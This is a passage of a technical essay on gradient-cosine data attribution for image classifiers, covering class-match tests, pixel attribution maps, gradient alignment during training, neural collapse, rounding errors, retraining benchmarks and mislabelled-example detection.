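The standard defence of the identical class test is that it was only ever a minimal requirement, so neither its easiness nor the controls above count against it. Hanawa and colleagues also ask researchers not to reject new scores for failing the test when those scores serve other purposes, such as cleaning data.

That defence justifies ruling scores out but not choosing among the scores that remain, because a score can pass by using the labels. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluation Criteria for Instance-based Explanation* (2020), had another test of this kind. For a training image that the model classifies correctly, the top-scoring training image had to be that image itself. As the paper points out, any cosine score passes, because the cosine of a vector with itself is 1.

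The same version gives a second reason for expecting a matching class, based on the model rather than the user. A model can recognise a new "5" only because it has seen other 5s, so its prediction must depend heavily on them. This is plausible for the class as a whole, but it doesn't follow that the single most relevant image must be a 5, since a classifier also learns what a 5 is from the 3s and 6s it must distinguish from 5s.

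There is little evidence about users. When Tohoku University (2021) announced the research, it said it expected that people would not accept a dog as the grounds for "cat", but it gave no measurement. The paper cites a 2003 experiment by Cunningham and colleagues in which explanations based on past cases could make people more confident in a model's predictions. That result supports showing examples, but the experiment didn't compare examples of the right class with examples of the wrong one.

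More confidence is also not always desirable, because wrong predictions get matching examples too. An explanation that is equally reassuring for right and wrong answers can't help anyone tell them apart. Showing occasional mismatches might even be useful if they were more common when the model was wrong.

The documentation for Alibi, an open-source library for explaining models, repeats the finding that the gradient dot product fails the identical class test, while the gradient cosine is very likely to return examples of the same class. Seldon, the company behind Alibi, suggests reading a match as "This X is a Y because a similar instance X′ is a Y." The relabelling argument undermines the "because". If the network had called the same photograph a truck, the gradient cosine would very probably have returned a truck, and the explanation would have seemed just as plausible.

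Users see the retrieved picture as well as its label, though, and may learn something from it. If a model misclassifies a cat on a red blanket as a dog, and the method retrieves a training picture of a dog on the same blanket, a user might suspect that the blanket caused the error.

### Which part of the training image matters

Bacha and George try to find the blanket automatically. Their method, training feature attribution, starts from a training image with a high gradient cosine and asks how the score would change if each of its pixels changed slightly:

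$$\text{map}(x_z) = \nabla_{x_z} \cos\big(g(q), g(z)\big)$$

Here $x_z$ is the training image. The result has one value per pixel and colour channel, and the match depends most on the pixels with large values. Because these maps are noisy, Bacha and George average them over several copies of the training image (50 in their main examples), each with random noise added.

The map depends on both the query and the training image. For a training photograph containing a person and a dog, a query labelled "person" highlighted the person, and one labelled "dog" highlighted the dog. This is more than a class match, because the map separates two objects within one image. But the two queries differed in both picture and label, so the label alone could have moved the highlight. Changing the label on a single query while keeping its picture the same would test this.

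Bacha and George tested the maps on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network and 5,000 images held out of training. For each of 50 test images, they took the 20 held-out images with the highest gradient cosines. They kept only the most highlighted pixels in each, replaced the rest with the average colour of the dataset, and trained the network on the result for one step. The table gives the average change in the test image's loss; lower is better.

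| Share of pixels kept | Highlighted pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highlighted pixels helped more than random ones at every share up to 60%. These differences were statistically significant, but the difference at 70% was not. The whole image helped most, so the map doesn't isolate everything useful in the image.

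Random pixels are a weak comparison, however, because scattered dots destroy the shape of an object. A map that outlined the object regardless of the query might have beaten them too. The test also takes only a single step on held-out images, though Bacha and George describe it as retraining. It measures what the network would learn from those pixels now, and can't show what the network learned from its actual training images.

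Their test with a planted shortcut addresses that question more directly. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep images. The network learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. A standard heat map of such a test image highlighted the sheep but couldn't reveal the shortcut, because the image contained no square. The gradient cosine returned training images of sheep with the square, and the pixel map highlighted the square.

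The retrieval itself is less informative than it sounds. If every training sheep had a square, any score that favoured sheep would return an image with one. The result also depended on the query's label. With two classes, labelling the query "cow", as the network did, would have reversed the ranking and put cows without squares at the top. The pixel map is more informative than the retrieval here.

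In a follow-up with dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, they varied the share of dog images that carried a patch from none to all. They then added the patch to test images of ships and examined the training images whose gradients most opposed each test image's gradient. As more dogs carried the patch, the network mistook patched ships for dogs more often, and a larger share of the highlighted pixels lay inside the patch.

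Yolcu and colleagues planted a shortcut to test whether the score finds more than the label. They marked 30% of the training images of one class, put the same mark on test images of the other classes, and used as queries the test images that the network now assigned to the marked class. A query passed if its top-scoring training image carried the mark. A score that only matched labels would pass about 30% of the time. Output gradients passed 97.7% of the time on handwritten digits, and their compressed version passed 50% of the time on CIFAR-10. The mark rarely changed the CIFAR-10 network's predictions, which left only 72 queries, but 50% is still well above 30%. Here the score did pick out the images that had caused the mistake from others with the same label.

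In all of these experiments the researchers knew what they had planted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained models to rely on artificial signals, tested three kinds of explanation, including rankings of training examples, and concluded that these may not help a user detect an unknown signal. For example, a user looking at the top-scoring sheep may notice only that the label is right and overlook the red square, unless they already suspect it.

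## How class alignment changes during training

The retrieval tests used networks at the end of training, but the cosine between two images' gradients changes as a network learns. Fort and colleagues measured the average cosine at successive stages, from random weights to overfitting. They call this alignment "stiffness". In a stiff network, a gradient step on one image also lowers the loss on others.

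Stiffness has two versions. Cosine stiffness is the mean gradient cosine over many pairs of images. Sign stiffness scores each pair +1 if a step on one image helps the other and −1 if it harms it, then averages the scores. If 60% of pairs help each other and 40% harm each other, the sign stiffness is 0.2, even if every cosine is tiny. The sign version shows relations between classes more clearly, and the cosine version is more useful within a class.

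Fort and colleagues trained a convolutional network with three layers of 16, 32 and 32 channels, a fully connected network, and ResNet20, a small residual network. At chosen stages of training, they froze the weights and computed gradients for a fixed set of images, typically about 500 for datasets with ten classes and 3,000 for CIFAR-100. They compared the gradients of pairs of different images and averaged the results separately for same-class and different-class pairs.

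Some pairs contained two training images, some two validation images, and some one of each, which is the closest case to attribution. All three kinds behaved very similarly, so on average a query's gradient aligns about as well with images of its class that the network never trained on as with training images of that class. A high cosine similarity with an image therefore isn't evidence that the network learned from it.

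### From random weights to overfitting

In an untrained network, gradients from the same class already align, while gradients from different classes show no consistent relation. While training is still improving the network, alignment within classes stays high and alignment between classes rises, as long as the network is powerful enough to learn the dataset. Once the network overfits, both averages fall towards zero, even for pairs of training images. The main plots use Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. In the supplement, Fort and colleagues repeat the class-by-class measurement for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at four stages of training and report the same behaviour.

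One proposed explanation for the initial alignment is that images in a class share crude features, such as overall brightness or average colour. The residual can explain the alignment without any shared features. An untrained network gives every image nearly the same probabilities, so two images with the same label have nearly identical residuals. For images with different labels, the result depends on how the random initial weights distribute probability among the classes. Suppose the network gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.4, whatever the image, and splits the rest evenly. The residual cosine is then −0.41 for pairs that include the favoured class and 0.06 for other pairs with different labels.

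The residual may also explain why BERT was an exception. When Fort and colleagues fine-tuned this language model to judge how two sentences relate, alignment between classes started negative and rose towards zero. That task has three classes. If errors are spread evenly, the cosine between the residuals of examples with different labels is −0.5 for three classes, compared with −0.11 for ten.

On CIFAR-100, alignment also reflects categories that were not used as training labels. The dataset groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses, such as aquatic mammals. Fort and colleagues trained ResNet20 on the 100 classes to about 60% test accuracy. Images from different classes in the same superclass aligned better than images from different classes in general, but less well than images of the same class. Images also aligned by whether they showed living or non-living things, though this pattern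 was weaker.

Shared confusions could produce some of the alignment within a superclass. If the network gives both a beaver and a dolphin some probability of being a seal, the seal entries of their residuals raise the cosine. But confusing the beaver and the dolphin with each other lowers it, so we can't tell from the residuals alone how much alignment to expect within a superclass.

### Why the averages fall

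Fort and colleagues attribute the fall to features becoming more specific, so that late in training, an improvement on one image depends on details that other images lack. Other explanations are possible, and they have different consequences for the gradient cosine.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, found a similar rise and fall with another measure, which they call coherence:

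$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert \text{average of } g \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert g \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\alpha$ by the number of images in the sample gives the average number of images that a step on one image helps, counting that image. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, this number rose from about 1 to about 40 within the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and was back to about 1 by the end. Chatterjee and Zielinski also measured coherence in AlexNet, an older convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10. They describe the same broad pattern across their datasets and architectures.

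Coherence can fall even if the gradients' directions don't change. Suppose 100 images have identical gradients, so each step helps all 100. If the network then fits 99 of them and their gradients shrink almost to zero, coherence drops from 100 to about 1, but every pair still has a cosine similarity of 1. Because cosine similarity ignores length, shrinking gradients can't by themselves explain the fall in cosine similarity that Fort and colleagues measured.

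Reaching a minimum of the training loss doesn't explain it either. The average gradient is zero there, but gradients can average to zero and still be perfectly aligned within each class. With ten classes of equal size and gradients of equal length, this happens when the cosine is 1 within classes and −1/9 between them.

Seleznova and colleagues describe a mechanism that would make the average fall, but for a different loss. Their theory covers networks trained with squared error, and it assumes that the tangent kernel takes only three values: $\gamma_d$ for an image with itself, $\gamma_c$ for two images of the same class and $\gamma_n$ for two images of different classes. If each class has $m$ images, differences between the classes' average errors shrink at the rate

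$$(\gamma_d - \gamma_c) + m(\gamma_c - \gamma_n)$$

while an individual image's deviation from its class average shrinks at the rate $\gamma_d - \gamma_c$. With values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class, the rates are 2,000.5 and 0.5.

The average error of each class therefore vanishes long before the individual errors do. From then on, the errors within a class cancel. For example, the cat output is too low for some cats and too high for others. The gradients of these two groups point in opposite directions, so the average cosine within the class is close to zero, even though the kernel separates the classes perfectly.

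With cross-entropy, the residuals can't cancel in this way, because two residuals with the same label always have a cosine above 1/2. So if Fort and colleagues used cross-entropy, the fall must come from the part of the gradient that depends on the image, unless numerical errors caused it.

Chatterjee and Zielinski observed such a loss of alignment in AlexNet's first convolutional layer when the network memorised images of pure noise. The gradients in that layer were nearly perpendicular to one another, while those in the fully connected layers stayed well aligned. Noise images have no common patterns for early filters to learn, so this is an extreme case of what Fort and colleagues propose.

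### A low average and a good best match

Retrieval can be near-perfect even when the average cosine within a class is low, because the identical class test considers only the top-scoring candidate. Suppose 495 of a query's 500 same-class candidates have a cosine of 0 with it and the other five have a cosine of 0.6. The average is only 0.006, but the query passes the test as long as none of the 4,500 candidates from other classes scores above 0.6.

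The spread of the scores matters more here than a small difference in averages. Suppose the cosines follow normal distributions, with an average of 0.05 for the right class and 0 for the others.

| Standard deviation, right class | Standard deviation, other classes | Typical best score, right class | Typical best score, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

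If cosine similarities are equally spread in every class, the highest one comes from another class slightly more often than not, because the other classes have nine times as many candidates. If the right class has twice the spread, the highest similarity nearly always comes from that class, even though its average similarity is no higher.

Another measurement by Fort and colleagues suggests how a wide spread could arise. They plotted the alignment of same-class images against the distance between the images, defined as one minus the cosine of their pixels. Identical images have a gradient cosine of 1. Average alignment falls with distance and reaches zero at what they call the dynamical critical length. As this length shrinks during training, most same-class pairs lose their alignment and the average falls, but very similar images can stay aligned. The supplement includes the same plots for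 a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

This fits the retrieval results but doesn't fully explain them. Fort and colleagues studied distance only within classes, so their plots don't show whether equally similar images from other classes also stay aligned. The experiments also used different networks, and Hanawa and colleagues' small network may never have overfitted enough for its average alignment to fade.

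Training with a higher learning rate also shortened the critical length at the same training loss, so each step affected a smaller neighbourhood of images. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that higher learning rates made the kernel's leading directions match the labels better, in a VGG-11 network trained with squared error on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The two findings are compatible because the kernel contains no residuals, and its match with the labels over a whole sample is weak evidence of how far alignment extends within one class.

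### Neural collapse

When training continues after a network fits every training image, the network often approaches a state that Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020. The feature vectors of each class converge to their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far apart as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two for $C$ classes. The rows of the final weight matrix line up with these class means, and the network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

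Under complete collapse, the final layer's gradient cosine would separate classes perfectly but could not rank images within a class. Any two training images of cats would have a feature cosine of 1. If the biases favour no class, the network would also spread each image's remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, so the residual cosine and therefore the gradient cosine would be 1 too.

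Real networks do not fully reach this state. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. Its features collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. They then reconstructed ten labels by clustering the features, and a linear classifier trained with those labels identified the original class of more than 93% of test images. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

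Cosine similarity can rank examples by these differences even when they are tiny, because a ranking needs only the order of the scores, so 0.9999 ranks above 0.9998. But not every network preserves the differences. Yang and colleagues found the smaller clusters in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and how clear they were depended on the learning rate, the weight decay and how different the merged classes were. In a network trained on CIFAR-100's superclasses, bicycles and motorcycles blended, while buses stayed separate from both. This may help explain why the last-layer features of MobileNetV2 did poorly in the subclass test.

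The tangent kernel covers the earlier layers too. In the three-value model, the gradient cosine is the residual cosine times $\gamma_c/\gamma_d$ for two images of the same class, and times $\gamma_n/\gamma_d$ for images of different classes. With $\gamma_d = 1$, $\gamma_c = 0.5$ and $\gamma_n = 0.1$, the lowest possible score for the same class is 0.25 and the highest for a different class is 0.05, so a truck could never outrank a cat for a cat query. Among the cats, only the residual would affect the ranking, because they would all have the same kernel value.

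Seleznova and colleagues found class blocks in the kernels of VGG16, ResNet20 and DenseNet40 trained on CIFAR-10. They computed each kernel on only 4 or 12 images per class, and they note that real kernel values vary widely, so the block model is a simplification. Some networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and generalised well without collapsing. They conclude that kernel alignment with the classes is more widespread than collapse.

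Later studies suggest that collapse is not universal. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) links it to the training algorithm, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) argues that it may not occur in standard training. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the training loss and the spread within classes can shrink on different time scales, so a training loss near zero doesn't show that a network has collapsed.

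*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses class structure in gradients to detect unfamiliar inputs. It averages the gradients of each class and flags a new image if its gradient lies mostly outside the space these averages span. It had the best average performance of the methods compared across six benchmarks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which suggests that gradients concentrate along a few class directions. However, the method by default differentiates only the highest class score, so some of the separation between classes is built in, as in the output-gradient score of Yolcu and colleagues.

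### When a fitted image's gradient is almost zero

In exact arithmetic, even a tiny gradient has a clear direction. But computers round numbers, and Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) show in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that standard software rounds the residual unevenly. The software computes the label entry as $p_y - 1$, which becomes zero when $p_y$ is close enough to 1 to be rounded to exactly 1. The other entries are small positive numbers, which the computer can still represent accurately.

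The threshold depends on the number format. Barron and colleagues express it as a margin $m$, where $p_y = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. In the common 32-bit format, the label entry becomes zero at a margin of about 16.6, when the other classes' total probability is around 0.00000006. In bf16, a 16-bit format, it becomes zero at about 5.5, when the label's probability is only 99.6%. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this softmax collapse, and found that it could reduce the label's gradient to zero for a large fraction of the training examples in small networks learning arithmetic.

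This rounding removes the label's entry from the gradient cosine. For example, a query labelled "cat" may have nearly all its remaining probability on "dog", while the network has fitted the training images so well that their label entries round to zero.

| Training image | Exact residual cosine | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, remaining probability on "dog" | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Cat, remaining probability on "truck" | 0.50 | 0.00 |
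| Truck, remaining probability on "dog" | 0.50 | 0.71 |

After rounding, the truck ties with the better-matching cat and beats the other one. The bound of one half no longer holds.

Dividing by the gradient lengths can cause a separate error, because programs often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If both gradients have length $10^{-5}$ and the constant is $10^{-8}$, a cosine of 0.9 becomes about 0.009. Well-fitted images then drop down the ranking, and in a heavily overfitted network the average cosine could fade for this reason alone.

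Barron and colleagues fix the rounding error by computing the residual's label entry as minus the sum of the other entries. Another solution works for the gradient cosine, because the factor $1-p_y$ cancels in every layer. One can compute the wrong-class distribution directly from the scores, subtract one at the label, and backpropagate the result in place of the residual. The resulting gradient has the same direction but does not shrink as the network grows more confident.

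### Choosing checkpoints

Even an accurately computed gradient at the end of training shows only what the network could still learn from an image, which may differ from what it learned earlier. For example, a photograph of a cat may have helped the network distinguish cats from trucks in the first epoch. If the network's only remaining error at the end is that it assigns some probability to "dog", the final residual contains almost no information about that earlier distinction.

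Using several checkpoints recovers some of the training history. TracIn does this with dot products, which large gradients can dominate. Hammoudeh and Lowd's GAS, which *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) describes as a renormalised TracIn, uses cosines instead. According to *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), Hammoudeh and Lowd argued that other estimators rely too much on examples and training steps with high loss. LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, also combines cosines across checkpoints. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains its use of cosines as a way to stop long answers from dominating.

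Suppose two gradients each have length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 at an early checkpoint, and each have length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9 at a late one. Their dot products are 20 and 0.009, so the late checkpoint contributes almost nothing to the sum. Averaging the cosines instead gives 0.55 and counts both checkpoints equally. However, equal weighting loses TracIn's link to the training run. If the network's parameters barely changed at the late checkpoint, the 0.9 describes an update that had almost no effect.

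This favours checkpoints saved while the loss is falling. Yang and colleagues' findings also support including them. When they trained on merged labels, the features first separated by original class and only later collapsed towards the merged labels. Gradients from the middle of training may therefore distinguish images within a class better than those at the end, but confirming this would require a subclass test at several checkpoints.

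Batch normalisation can distort the alignment measured at early checkpoints. It rescales activations using statistics from the current batch, but to get a gradient for a single image, researchers usually replace those statistics with running averages. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that these averages lag behind when the loss changes quickly, which greatly inflates the measured alignment.

Adding checkpoints doesn't weaken the label's influence. If the query's label stays the same, the bound of one half on its residual cosines holds at every checkpoint, so it also holds for the cosines' averages across checkpoints.

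## Retraining and planted errors: whether same-class matches are the examples that mattered

A training image can look like the query, share its label and have a gradient pointing the same way, yet the network might have made the same prediction without training on it. The retrieval tests measure this resemblance, not counterfactual influence, which is the change in a prediction when the network is retrained with an image removed or given a different weight.

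### Leaving out one image

The simplest version removes a single training example $z$. Let $\theta$ be the parameters after training on everything and $\theta_{\setminus z}$ the parameters after training without $z$. The leave-one-out effect on the query $q$ is

$$\tau(z, q) = \ell(q;\theta_{\setminus z}) - \ell(q;\theta)$$

If $\tau$ is positive, the network does worse on the query when trained without $z$, so $z$ helped. But two networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights also have different losses. If that difference is larger than $\tau$, we can learn little about $z$ from one retraining.

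Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this noise in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They trained a two-layer convolutional network on 500 CIFAR-10 images and examined all 250,000 pairings of those images with 500 test images. They collected 50 sets of weights with each training image included and 50 without it, taking the last five checkpoints from each of ten training runs. They then used a t-test to check whether the average effect differed from zero, and applied the same test to the scores of several attribution methods. The table gives the p-values, averaged over all pairs. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out noise.

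| | Starting weights vary | Only the order of images varies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.692 | 0.487 |
| Influence function | 0.575 | 0.484 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.587 | 0.517 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.356 | 0.236 |

If no image had any effect and the test were perfectly calibrated, the p-values would average 0.5. So retraining showed no detectable effect for a typical pair. The gradient cosine varied less from network to network than the effect it was supposed to estimate, and Nguyen, Seo and Oh call it overconfident.

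The labels probably explain much of that stability. They are the same in all 50 networks, so the bound of one half on the residual cosine holds in every network. The stability is a problem only if someone reads the score as an estimate of what retraining would do.

On a smaller task with three handwritten digits, no tested method's average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. The scores did correlate with the effect of one more training step on the image, which is what a gradient describes. A few pairs had effects distinguishable from noise, and Nguyen, Seo and Oh recommend trusting attribution only for those.

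These training sets were tiny. One image is only a fifty-thousandth of the full CIFAR-10 training set, so its effect there is likely to be even smaller. Exact influences are easier to compute for very simple models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) computes them on CIFAR-10 for a classifier with 1,800 parameters, but that model classifies only 38.7% of test images correctly.

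### Predicting what networks trained on half the data will do

Removing many images at once has a larger effect, and Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) used this in *TRAK* to build the linear datamodeling score. For CIFAR-10, they drew 100 random subsets, each with half of the training images, and trained five ResNet-9 networks on each subset. For each query, they averaged the outputs of the five networks trained on each subset, which gave 100 actual outputs. An attribution method predicts each of these outputs by adding up its scores for the images in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 actual outputs, averaged over 2,000 queries. It is 1 if the method ranks the subsets correctly for every query and around 0 if its predictions are unrelated to the actual outputs.

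A method can be perfect on the identical class test and nearly useless for predicting the effect of retraining on different subsets. Suppose a score is 1 for every training image of the query's class and 0 for all others. If the query is a cat, the score's prediction for a subset is the number of cats in it. A random half of CIFAR-10 contains 2,500 cats on average, with a standard deviation of only about 34. The score can therefore distinguish subsets only by small differences in the number of cats, and 34 extra cats among 2,500 will hardly change how the network classifies one photograph.

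The method in this comparison most similar to gradient cosine was GAS, by Hammoudeh and Lowd, which combines cosines from several checkpoints. Park and colleagues acknowledge that measures of gradient agreement and feature similarity often produce "qualitatively compelling results", but conclude that neither kind makes meaningful predictions about retraining on neural networks of this size. Influence functions also did badly.

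TRAK, their own method, did much better, although it starts from the same directions as the gradient cosine. It differentiates the output $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the label. Since the loss is $-\log p$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta f$$

The two gradients differ only in sign and length, so the cosine between two examples is the same whichever one is used. With a single model, TRAK's score for training image $i$ is

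$$\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $\phi$ is a randomly projected gradient of $f$ and $\Phi$ stacks those of all training images. The factor $1-p_i$ gives little weight to images that the network already fits, and it is exactly the factor that cancels in a cosine. The inverse matrix shrinks directions that many training gradients share, which should include whatever all cats have in common. TRAK also averages over several networks trained on random subsets and sets small scores to zero.

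Park and colleagues' method predicts the effects of retraining well, and in the examples they display, nearly all of the most helpful training images have the query's class and nearly all of the most harmful ones have another. So the same-class matches from gradient cosine are not wrong. The two methods must differ in which images of that class they choose and how much weight they give them.

### Training the finished network a little further

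Retraining from scratch may be the wrong standard for a score computed on one finished network. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that someone who has only the final model can't measure how much an image contributed to it, but can measure how sensitive the model is to that image now. They propose continuing training from the final weights, once with the image and once without it, and comparing the query's loss in the two cases. To reduce noise, they average over 100 random orders of the training data.

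A first-order approximation of this procedure gives the gradient dot product, without dividing by the gradients' lengths. In experiments on tables, images and text, the dot product generally matched the results of further training better than the gradient cosine did. Both matched best after a little further training and got worse as it continued. Influence functions were steadier but never matched as well as the first-order methods did at their best.

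On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues used a ResNet-9 with 50 training images and 100 test images, and agreement was much lower than on tabular data for every method. The gradient cosine did better than the dot product in one respect. For each test image, they sorted the 50 measured effects from lowest to highest, then averaged the sorted lists. The resulting curve was shaped like a hockey stick because a few training images helped a lot and hardly any did much harm. The cosine's curve was closer to this shape than the dot product's.

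That is weak evidence for the cosine, because sorting removes the record of which image had which effect. The shape itself may come from class membership. About five of 50 random CIFAR-10 images share the query's class, and if mainly those five helped, we would expect a few helpful images among many neutral ones.

The dispute over standards matters in practice because the two standards produce very different results. Wei and colleagues also retrained from scratch on two tables of engineering data, and the gradient-based scores were almost uncorrelated with what retraining showed.

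### Removing only images of the query's class

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) tested attribution methods by retraining in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, each method chose a set of training images. The researchers removed that set, retrained a ResNet-9 from scratch and checked whether it now misclassified the test image. Methods could choose only training images with the test image's label, so matching the class gave none of them an advantage. The researchers imposed this restriction to offset some methods' tendency to favour the same class, for which they cite Hanawa and colleagues.

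The paper's own methods score a set of images by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without it. Removing the sets they picked caused the most misclassifications on CIFAR-10 at every set size, with TRAK very close behind. Every removed image had the same class as the query, so the differences in results come entirely from which images of that class each method picked. Sharing the query's class is therefore far from enough to make an image important.

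They did not test the gradient cosine, but their score for a single image resembles RelatIF, which is a cosine after a correction for curvature. Dividing by length therefore does not by itself prevent a score from predicting the effects of removal. Their score also leaves out the training image's label. For every candidate, they differentiate the output for the query's true class, and labels affect only which images are candidates.

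### Mislabelled images

Planted errors provide a known answer without retraining thousands of networks. Yolcu and colleagues randomly changed some training labels before training their CIFAR-10 network. They then scored every training image for every test prediction and ranked the training images by the sum of their absolute scores. To evaluate the ranking, they counted how many wrong labels turn up as one goes down the list and took the area under that curve, rescaled so that 1 is the best possible ranking, 0 the worst and 0.5 chance.

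| | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function (last layer only) | 0.907 | 0.991 |
| *DualView* | 0.826 | 0.709 |
| Output-gradient similarity (compressed) | 0.276 | 0.108 |
| Output-gradient similarity (full) | – | 0.030 |

The similarity score is the output-gradient score from the retrieval tests, which is closely related to the gradient cosine. Its results are far below chance, meaning it separates mislabelled images from the rest but ranks them at the bottom. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.276 into 0.724 and 0.030 into 0.970.

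This happens because the final layer adds to the score only if the training label equals the predicted class. A truck labelled "truck" scores well with all the trucks in the test set, but a truck labelled "cat" gets a score only with cats, and its total is low because it does not share their features.

A loss-gradient cosine would have the same problem under this ranking. Suppose there are ten queries, one from each class, and the network spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes. Let $a$ be a truck image's feature cosine with other trucks and $b$ its feature cosine with images of other classes, both positive. In the final layer, a correctly labelled truck scores $a$ with the truck query and $-b/9$ with each of the others, so its absolute scores add up to $a + b$. A truck labelled "cat" that the network still confidently classifies as a truck scores $-0.75a$ with the truck query, $0.75b$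 with the cat query and 0 with the other eight. Its absolute scores add up to $0.75(a+b)$, a quarter less than the correctly labelled truck's.

The dot product reverses the order. If the network gives the correctly labelled truck a probability of 0.95, the mislabelled truck's residual is about 27 times as long as the correctly labelled truck's, and its total is 20 times as large. The same difference in length also helps influence functions.

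Adding up absolute values also discards the sign. If the signs are kept, the correct truck's total is $a - b$ and the mislabelled truck's is $-0.75(a - b)$. As long as trucks resemble each other more than they resemble other things, the first is positive and the second negative. The poor result in the poisoning test therefore comes partly from the ranking rule, which Yolcu and colleagues chose in order to treat all methods alike.

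### Using the class to find errors

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, a different team from the one that measured retraining noise, keep the sign of the similarity. Their method finds errors in text datasets by comparing each suspect example with a small reference set of examples known to be clean. They average the similarities within each class of the reference set and keep the lowest of these averages. They do this because a mislabelled example has a strongly negative similarity only with examples of its true class, which is unknown, and its similarities with the other classes are mostly noise. The usual procedure includes that noise, because it averages over the whole reference set and treats the examples with the lowest averages as the most likely errors.

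This change improved error detection with influence functions, gradient dot products and TracIn, but not with the gradient cosine. They attribute most of the noise to a few clean examples with very long gradients, and say the cosine already removes it by dividing by the length of the clean gradient. The cosine also divides by the length of the suspected example's gradient, which removes a useful sign of an error.

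They propose dividing only by the length of the clean example's gradient, but did not test this. The division makes a difference only when scores from many clean examples are averaged, because it stops a few of them from dominating the average.

The loss of information did less harm than this account suggests. With 50 clean examples per class, 86.7% of the gradient cosine's top tenth of suspects were real errors, compared with 72.4% for the dot product. With 100 per class, the dot product did better, with 88.0% to the cosine's 84.5%. The cosine's results varied less with the size of the reference set.

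### A mislabelled image that looks like the query

Suppose the query is the cat photograph from the earlier examples, to which the network assigns probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.28 for dog and 0.02 for truck. Its label is the network's own prediction, "cat". The training set contains a very similar cat photograph mislabelled "dog". The table compares this mislabelled photograph with an ordinary training photograph of a cat and with one of a real dog that is hard for the network to classify. All feature vectors have length 1, and the scores are for the final layer.

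| Training image | Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Feature cosine | Length of residual | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "cat" | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Difficult dog labelled "dog" | (0.28, 0.70, 0.02) | 0.80 | 0.41 | −0.13 | −0.79 |
| Cat labelled "dog", not fitted | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.95 | 1.29 | −0.50 | −0.95 |
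| Cat labelled "dog", memorised | (0.05, 0.93, 0.02) | 0.80 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.75 |

The feature cosine puts the mislabelled cat first if the network has not fitted it, so a user would see a cat labelled "dog" and could spot the mistake. The gradient cosine returns the ordinary cat and puts the mislabelled one last, so a user who looks only at the top of the list would miss it.

At the bottom of the list, the gradient cosine hardly distinguishes a wrong label from a hard example. The difficult dog scores −0.79 and the mislabelled cat −0.95, and a small change in their features could reverse the order. The dot product separates them by a factor of almost four because it keeps information about the network's confidence that normalising removes. The network confidently predicts a class other than the cat's given label, but its prediction for the dog is uncertain.

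The dot product loses its advantage once the network has memorised the wrong label, because the gradient shrinks. The mislabelled example still has a cosine of −0.75, but its dot product is only −0.03, which makes it look less harmful than the difficult dog, at −0.13.

The wrong label might also have changed the prediction. Suppose that after memorising it, the network classifies the query as a dog, with probabilities (0.45, 0.53, 0.02), so the query is now labelled "dog". The mislabelled cat then scores 0.78, while an ordinary dog with a feature cosine of 0.60 scores 0.59. The gradient cosine gives the highest score to the example that probably caused the error, because that example looks like the query and has the same wrong label.

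### Shortcuts and backdoors

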